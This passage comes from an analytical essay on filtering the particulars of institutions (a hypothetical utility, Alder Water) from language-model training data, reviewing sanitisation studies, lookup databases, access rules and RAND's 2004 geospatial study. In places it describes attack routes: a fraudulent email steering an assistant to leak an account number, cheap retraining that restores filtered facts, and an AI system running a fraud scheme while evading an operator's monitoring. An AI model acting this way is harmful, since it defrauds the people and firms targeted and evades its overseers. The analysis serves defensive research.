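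*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026), a paper on testing trading strategies, distinguishes two kinds of knowledge that a name can bring up: memorised outcomes, such as how a share moved on a certain date, and lasting beliefs, such as that Nvidia is a strong company. Its method queries a model about the same company at twelve different dates. Confidence that varies with the date suggests memorised outcomes, while steady confidence suggests a lasting belief, which the method tries to preserve as legitimate reasoning. A training filter that removes a company removes both kinds of knowledge because it can't separate them.

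### Training on scrubbed text

Most of these experiments altered the input to a trained model, but older studies that altered the training text show a similar pattern. In *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models*, Pal, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned and tested two small models, BART and GPT-2, on masked text. BART's accuracy at classifying film reviews stayed at 93.7%, and its score for sorting contract clauses stayed at 87.0. Its score for finding answers in a passage fell from 74.9 to 57.7.

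Cohen and colleagues found gains on that last kind of task, but they used numbered placeholders and left dates and numbers in place. Pal and colleagues masked dates too and gave every person the same label, so the text no longer shows which mentions refer to the same person. Much of this loss therefore comes from how the text was masked rather than missing knowledge about the people.

Medical records are a useful comparison because doctors need the content but seldom the patient's name. In *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models*, Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis (2024) compared two models trained on the same 2.8 billion words of Swedish health records, one with the original text and one with identifying details replaced by surrogates. They fine-tuned 300 versions on five medical tasks and found that surrogates preserved the data's usefulness at both stages of training.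 Both models started from a general Swedish model trained on ordinary text, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model is never trained on real names.

Vakili and colleagues review earlier studies, some of which found large losses in performance. In one, the F1 score fell from 0.862 to 0.728 when researchers trained software on surrogates and tested it on real records. In another, recall fell from 85% to 50%. In both studies the software had to find names and other personal details, so the surrogates had replaced what it was supposed to learn.

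### The cost of deleting too much

These older studies also give some evidence about general ability. When researchers trained small taggers on medical text, deleting whole sentences hurt performance more than inserting surrogates. In an earlier experiment by Vakili's team, pretraining on records with such sentences deleted did not measurably hurt performance on six tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that a large corpus contains more repetition than a small training set, so a model can learn what a deleted sentence would have taught it from other sentences.

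That reassurance has limits, because text that names institutions is concentrated in certain kinds of documents. A filter for firms and officials would remove far more from court judgments and business news than from physics textbooks. In the Persian experiment, deleting the sentences about 437 subjects removed 8.5% of the text. Replacing names with placeholders avoids most of this loss. In Cohen and colleagues' largest run, the model trained on placeholders scored 80.7% on a test of everyday physical reasoning, compared with 75.0% for the ordinary model.

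Detection errors also remove useful text. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) tested several tools on 204 referral letters to specialists. Presidio, the Microsoft tool described earlier, removed about 18% of the words that should have stayed. Llama 3.3 removed only 1.6% of them and also caught far more of the personal details. The paper points out that the usual scores treat losing "the" and losing a diagnosis as equal errors. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) gives the same warning about F1.

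A developer who worries about missing names may mark anything doubtful, which can make the data less useful. *The Text Beside the Image* (2026) measured this effect on a task that involves finding medications in clinical text. With surrogates and a strict rule for what to replace, the score did not detectably fall, but a looser rule lowered it slightly but significantly. Deußer and colleagues give a clearer example. Their tool mistook "Earth" and "Sun" for sensitive places and masked them in a question about solar eclipses. The model then chose the wrong answer, and a model trained on text masked this way would learn very little astronomy.

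### Who would lose what

Lawyers could still use a filtered model to classify documents. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) had three models predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. Masking people, organisations, places and dates never lowered the F1 score by more than 0.03, although the cases contained 86 such details on average. But legal research also requires citing cases by name. English lawyers cite *Salomon v A Salomon & Co*, named after its parties, for the rule that a company is legally separate from its owners. A filter that removed all company names would leave that rule in the corpus but remove the case name lawyers need to cite.

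A journalist who gives the model three of Alder Water's annual reports would lose little, because the answers are in the reports. A journalist who asks whether Alder Water's contractor has been in trouble elsewhere would lose more, because the model would have to connect names across documents nobody has given it. A national newspaper can pay for a company database to do this, but a local one may not be able to. Journalists would also have reason to distrust a list that institutions could nominate themselves for, because a company that expected an investigation could ask to be on it.

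Losing the model's recall would affect compliance staff at a bank least, because sanctions lists change often and the bank has to check payments against the current list anyway. But compliance staff also have to judge whether a news report about a customer is a warning sign. This task is similar to predicting a downgrade, where knowing the company helps.

A resident with a flooded street wants to know whom to ring, and a filtered model that can explain burst mains but can't name Alder Water is not much help. People who use a chatbot without a search tool would lose the most. An unfiltered model's answer might be out of date, especially if it names an official such as Tench, but the company that supplies a town rarely changes.

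### Everything or a short list

Removing every firm, official, account and facility would cause all these losses. It would also remove cases that people use to teach general knowledge. Chernobyl is a facility, and an explanation of reactor safety that couldn't mention it would be poor. If each document used its own placeholders for names, the model could still learn from a description of the accident, but it couldn't connect the engineering report with the history of the evacuation.

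Pal and colleagues tested a narrower kind of masking on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. They masked every type of detail they considered sensitive, then restored the types each task depended on.

| Task | Original | All types masked | Narrower masking | Still masked in the narrower version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic about a passage | 92.1% | 54.2% | 79.3% | Names, places, organisations |
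| School mathematics | 96.9% | 44.6% | 90.1% | Names, places, organisations |
| Working out dates | 92.8% | 40.6% | 86.3% | Names |
| Tracking who holds which object | 100.0% | 8.8% | 95.0% | Places, organisations, dates |

Most of the damage came from masking a few types of detail, and these differed between tasks. A developer training a general-purpose model can't choose which types to mask for each task, because the model learns all the tasks from the same corpus. Pal and colleagues limited the masking to certain types of detail, whereas a short list would limit it to certain entities, removing Alder Water but leaving other water companies in place. None of the studies described here compares these two options.

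Filtering only a short list of obscure entities removes little text, which is a strong reason to prefer it. At the 6,000 tokens per pumping station assumed earlier, deleting every sentence that names any of 10,000 stations removes about 0.1% of a corpus the size of the Persian one. The model would still learn about Chernobyl, *Salomon* and the large companies that people most often ask about.

The loss in reading should be smaller too. According to *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, models recall a lot about well-known shares but do little better than chance on obscure ones. A model that knows almost nothing about Alder Water has little background knowledge to lose and few facts for a filter to withhold. The entities whose removal does the least harm to usefulness may therefore also be those where removal changes least. That could change as larger models learn more from a few mentions. Most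 of the remaining loss would fall on people who deal with the listed institutions, such as Alder Water's customers, who would also benefit most if the filter protected their water supply.

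## Particulars supplied later by databases, search and further training

Filtering training data affects only what a model learns from that data. The model can still give a resident Alder Water's phone number by looking it up in a database, finding it with a search tool or reading it in a document that someone supplies. Further training on unfiltered text can also teach the model the number. Each of these routes can restore some of the usefulness lost to filtering, but each can also give particulars to someone who means harm.

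### Facts kept in a database

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) built models that learn language in the usual way but look up specific facts in a database. Their main aim was to reduce factual errors in small models.

The researchers first split each fact in the training text into an entity, a relation and a value. In "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", the entity is Napoleon, the relation is his birth date and the value is the date itself. GPT-4o annotated a small set of passages, and a second model helped discard annotations that were badly formed or unsupported by the preceding text. The researchers then trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on the remaining annotations and had it annotate about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced 54.6 million facts about 9.5 million entities.

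Each fact went into the database, and a lookup for it went into the training text just before the words that state it. In the Alder Water passage, a lookup for the entity "Alder Water" and the relation "repairs account" would follow the words "from account". The returned value, 4471-0932, would come next, and then the sentence would continue with the same number. The training program skipped the returned value when it calculated the loss, so the model learned to write lookups but was not trained to produce the values they returned.

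The finished model writes until it produces a marker that starts a lookup, then names an entity and a relation. The database compares the embedding of this query with those of the stored facts and returns the value of the closest one, or "unknown" if none is similar enough. The model then continues writing with the returned value in its context.

Zhao and colleagues compared four such models with ordinary models trained on the same text. In one test, the models wrote short biographies, and the researchers measured the share of claims that a trusted source supported. In the other, the models completed factual statements.

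| Weights and design | Test | Ordinary model | Database on | Database off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million, GPT-2 | Biographies | 10.7% | 20.6% | 14.9% |
| | Statements | 41.2% | 54.6% | 32.0% |
| 176 million, Llama 2 | Biographies | 10.1% | 30.6% | 11.3% |
| | Statements | 46.3% | 54.1% | 34.9% |
| 355 million, GPT-2 | Biographies | 14.4% | 23.9% | 10.4% |
| | Statements | 44.9% | 58.7% | 36.4% |
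| 382 million, Llama 2 | Biographies | 14.0% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| | Statements | 52.0% | 58.1% | 38.5% |

With its database on, the largest model came close to the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, which scored 34.0% on biographies and 60.5% on statements. The database did not harm general language ability, as the largest model averaged 37.8% over five tests of language understanding and its ordinary counterpart averaged 37.7%. However, random guessing would have scored 30.7%, so models this small had little general ability for the database to harm.

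The researchers also tested whether the design makes facts easy to remove. They used TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and trained a model with about a billion weights to look up the answers in a database. To remove 5% of the material, they deleted the matching entries. A statistical test then could not distinguish the model from one that had never trained on that material, and the edited model's other scores did not fall. The best competing method, which retrains the model to avoid the unwanted answers, made it somewhat less useful.

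Deleting a real company's facts would be harder. Zhao and colleagues assumed that the database contained everything about the invented authors. Facts about Alder Water would be spread over thousands of documents, and the annotating model would miss some of them.

### What the weights still hold

The last column of the table matters most for the proposal. With the database off, the four models still scored between 74% and 81% of what the ordinary models scored on factual statements. Zhao and colleagues take the drop as evidence that their models look facts up instead of memorising them, but acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights.

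Part of that score is guesswork. In one test item, the model must complete a description of a man born in 1968 as an Indian "actor", which it could guess. The researchers did not train a model on text without the facts, so it is unclear how high guessing alone would score. But the score may also understate what the models' weights contain, because the models had learned to rely on lookups and were tested with the database off.

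The training method could let facts into the model. The program doesn't train the model on the value a lookup returns, but it does train it on the same value when the sentence repeats it. Memorising the value there is of little use, because the model can copy it from the lookup. But if the annotating model missed the fact in another document, there is no lookup to copy from, and the model learns the fact in the normal way. The model also trains on the entity and relation names in every lookup, so it could learn that Alder Water has a repairs account without learning the number.

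A model can still learn from a value left visible in its training text, as it can from names that the training program skips. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested this on medical text. One set of models received the medical tokens as input but was not trained to predict them, while another set received a neutral marker in their place. Among the largest models, those given the marker needed roughly four times as much retraining to recover the lost ability as those given the tokens. The experiment covered a whole field rather than individual values, but it suggests that a developer should remove the values from the training text.

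For Alder Water, the stricter design would put a placeholder both in the lookup and in the sentence after it, and keep 4471-0932 only in the database. The model could still learn when to ask for an account number. Zhao and colleagues don't report training a model this way, so it is unknown how well such a model would use the returned values.

### Controlling who can look up a fact

Unlike a fact in the weights, a fact in a database can have its own access rule. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company offering a model could connect it to databases of sensitive biology only for trusted users. Institutions' particulars could be restricted in the same way, so that a payments clerk at Alder Water would get the account number and everyone else would get "unknown". A developer could also publish the model's weights and keep the database private.

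The lookup format also creates a useful record. A lookup for "Alder Water, repairs account" identifies the exact fact requested, whereas an ordinary web search may return a page with dozens of facts. An operator could set an alert for any user who requests the payment accounts of several utilities in one afternoon.

Fuzzy matching complicates the access rule because the database returns the closest entry. A request for "AWL contractor payments" might retrieve the protected number even though it names neither the firm nor the relation exactly. The software therefore has to check permission on the entry it is about to return, not on the wording of the request. It should also give the same reply for forbidden and missing entries, since a different reply would reveal that the forbidden entry exists.

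The access rule no longer protects a value once the model has retrieved it. If the clerk's assistant retrieves the account number and a fraudulent email then leads it to include the number in a reply, the number leaks even though the access rule worked as intended. The database is also an attractive target for theft, for the same reason as the protected list described earlier.

Another approach controls access with two versions of a model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that concentrate unwanted knowledge in a small part of the weights, so that the developer can remove that part for most users and keep it for trusted ones. This suits knowledge of a field such as virology better than particulars about institutions, because the full version would contain the particulars of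 every water company, while a clerk at one company doesn't need those of the others.

### Facts in a prompt or search result

Most models in use today get their facts from documents and web pages, which offer much less control than a database of single facts. When Zhao and colleagues gave an off-the-shelf GPT-2 model four relevant Wikipedia passages with each factual statement, its score rose from 28.4% to 75.8%, far above that of any of their database models. They point out that many of the answers appear word for word in Wikipedia, but a pumping station manager's name can also appear word for word at the foot of a repair notice.

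O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering affects this ability. Their filter for dual-use biology had two stages. The first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 scientific documents. Roughly 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. The second stage used a classifier to select which of the remaining documents to remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

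O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Their strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the corpus. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions that required them to complete the answer without seeing a list of options.

For the test with supplied facts, the researchers had another model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert who hadn't seen the abstract and trivial for one who had. The filtered models did well when given the abstract.

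This result is limited evidence about biology, because finding an answer in a paragraph is much easier than planning an experiment. But it is strong evidence about particulars, because anyone who can read a sentence such as "Alder Water pays the contractors from account 4471-0932" can use it without expertise. Training without names may even improve this kind of reading, as it did for the anonymised models that Cohen and colleagues trained.

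O'Brien and colleagues found one defence that worked against supplied text, called circuit breaking. This further stage of training disrupts a model's internal processing of an unwanted subject, so that the model fails even when the supplied text contains the answer. It would be hard to adapt to particular institutions, because a repair notice from Alder Water reads much like one from any other water company. The method would have to react to the name, and Alder Water could then not use the model for its own paperwork. None of the defences in the study, alone or combined, worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text.

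Filtering can still limit the model to the facts that its operator supplies. A filtered assistant that handles Alder Water's invoices will get information about Alder Water from them, but without web access it would have no information about the bank or the neighbouring utility unless the invoices included their details too. An unfiltered assistant would also have whatever it retained from training about all three.

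### Restoring knowledge by further training

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it on the material that the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted this for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and training on unrelated Wikipedia text restored none of the biology knowledge. But the researchers don't consider 10,000 steps many, because someone equipped to run 100 can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect finding good training text to be harder, and note that the dataset and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

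Maiwald and colleagues later estimated that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing if suitable text were already available. They also tested protein models, which predict the building blocks of proteins instead of words. Training these models on viral proteins restored nearly all of the performance lost by filtering those proteins out. Larger models needed more computing, but even the largest, with 3 billion weights, needed only about $80 of processor time.

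In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that removing information does not by itself guarantee slow recovery, because the advantage of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models can disappear under different test conditions.

Besides filtering out unwanted material, a developer can train the model against it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) regularly interrupted training on a filtered corpus to push the model away from medical text, the material they wanted to exclude. In a model with a billion weights, relearning this material then took more than 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone. For Alder Water, the developer would train the model to assign low probability to sentences about the company. This might leave a detectable sign that the company is on the protected list, so the developer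 would have to test for one.

### Short facts and technical fields

All of these experiments tried to restore knowledge of a broad subject. Facts about one firm should return much faster, because there are so few. Suppose someone collects 1,000 facts about Alder Water, writes each in 30 tokens and shows the model every sentence 100 times. That comes to 3 million tokens, about 1% of what O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full run costs roughly $50, so the computing would cost about 50 cents on a model of that size.

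Zhao and colleagues' forgetting test offers some direct evidence. For comparison, they trained an ordinary model on the 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. It quickly learned to predict the factual answers in a run of five passes through the data, or about 625 steps. They measured this on the training text, so it shows memorisation rather than understanding, but memorisation is enough for an attacker who wants an account number.

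Particulars hardly generalise, whereas a model trained on a library of biology papers can give answers that are not in any one of them, even to someone who doesn't understand the papers. A model that has learned Alder Water's account number is no closer to knowing the next company's, so whoever retrains it gets back little more than they put in. A person who already has the number could also just paste it into the prompt. Retraining is therefore a poor way to attack a single company, even though it is cheap.

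Further training makes more sense for someone who wants to restore facts about thousands of institutions at once, without searching for them each time. Most of the work is then collecting the text. For published facts, a program could gather company websites, tenders and local news without the expertise that a biology dataset requires, so the difficulty of collecting data offers less protection than it did in O'Brien and colleagues' case. For unpublished facts, the attacker would first need to obtain the documents.

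Ordinary developers could also restore particulars by accident. Training on unrelated text did not restore the filtered biology, but almost any update with recent news would name firms and officials. If Alder Water trained a model on its own emails, the model would learn about Tench and the repairs account, and no access rule would cover what it learned. Every later stage of training therefore needs the same filter, and a company that wants its assistant to know the company's particulars would do better to keep them in a database.

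### When other sources have the same facts

Governments faced a similar problem after the September 11 attacks in 2001, when American agencies began withdrawing maps and other geographical data from their websites. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency asked the research organisation RAND to find out whether such data could help an attacker. RAND's study, *Mapping the Risks* (2004), compared what an attacker would want to know with what the government published.

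The researchers searched more than 5,000 federal web pages and identified 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive information about important sites. They judged that fewer than 6% would be useful to an attacker, that fewer than 1% were both useful and hard to find elsewhere, and that none were essential. In a much less thorough search, they found more than 300 other sources of similar information, including businesses, universities and local governments. *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004), RAND's press release about the study, reports that four databases were both useful and unique, and that the agencies had already withdrawn all four.

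These results depend on the researchers' judgment of what attackers need, and the researchers warn that their sample can't prove that federal data gives attackers no special benefit. They found that information for choosing and locating a target was abundant, while detailed and current information about a site's layout, weaknesses and security was scarce. This distinction applies well to the proposal. They also singled out weak points in a network that are not obvious or widely known, because publishing their location could give an attacker new information.

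Removing the name and address of Alder Water from training data would therefore achieve very little, since both are on any map. Information about who approves repairs at Quarry Road and which account pays for them is scarcer. It is also less likely to be in a public corpus. Where it is, perhaps because someone uploaded an internal manual, there are few copies to delete, and deleting them hardly reduces the model's usefulness.

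RAND proposed that officials deciding whether to restrict a dataset ask whether it would help an attacker, whether the same information is available elsewhere, and whether the gain in security is worth the loss to legitimate users. A developer could ask the same questions about each entry on a protected list. Some agencies had put their data behind passwords instead of deleting it, and a developer could similarly move a fact from the training text to a controlled database.

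The study is less reassuring about AI than about the attackers of 2004. It left out the risk that someone could create new sensitive information by combining data from different sources, and language models do this well. RAND's search of federal sources took several person-months. An AI agent could read as many pages in a small fraction of that time, so scattering facts over hundreds of websites no longer protects them as it once did. But an AI system without a body or a human helper can't go and look at a pumping station, and RAND's argument relied on direct observation as one of the main alternatives.

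### What delay is worth

Supporters of removal can reply that a barrier can be useful without being impassable. If attackers have to search, collect documents or retrain a model, some will give up and others will make mistakes. Much of ordinary security works this way, and O'Brien and colleagues present filtering as one layer of defence among several.

The delay from having to look up a fact offers little protection against an AI agent with a search tool, which may need only seconds to find a published name. The lookups offer more protection because an operator can monitor them. A system that tries to defraud 10,000 utilities, and needs three facts about each, can prepare the whole scheme without making any outside requests if the facts are in its weights. Otherwise it has to make about 30,000 lookups, and an operator who is watching has a good chance of noticing long before the last one.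 With a single target, however, the three lookups would look like normal use.

This advantage depends on who runs the model. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them on a private computer has no operator watching them, and can collect the documents slowly from many websites. The filter then only adds some preparation, which that person needs to do once and can share with others.

Attackers who lack information can also change their plans, and RAND found that they have wide freedom to choose another target or method. If a developer filters out Alder Water but leaves in the water company across the river, an attacker who only wants money can switch to the neighbour, whose details are still in the model. Removing the particulars of every water company in the region would prevent this, but the longer list would make the model less useful. The wider removal would also matter less against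 an attacker with a grudge against Alder Water in particular, who has a reason to keep looking and may already know where Maria Tench works.
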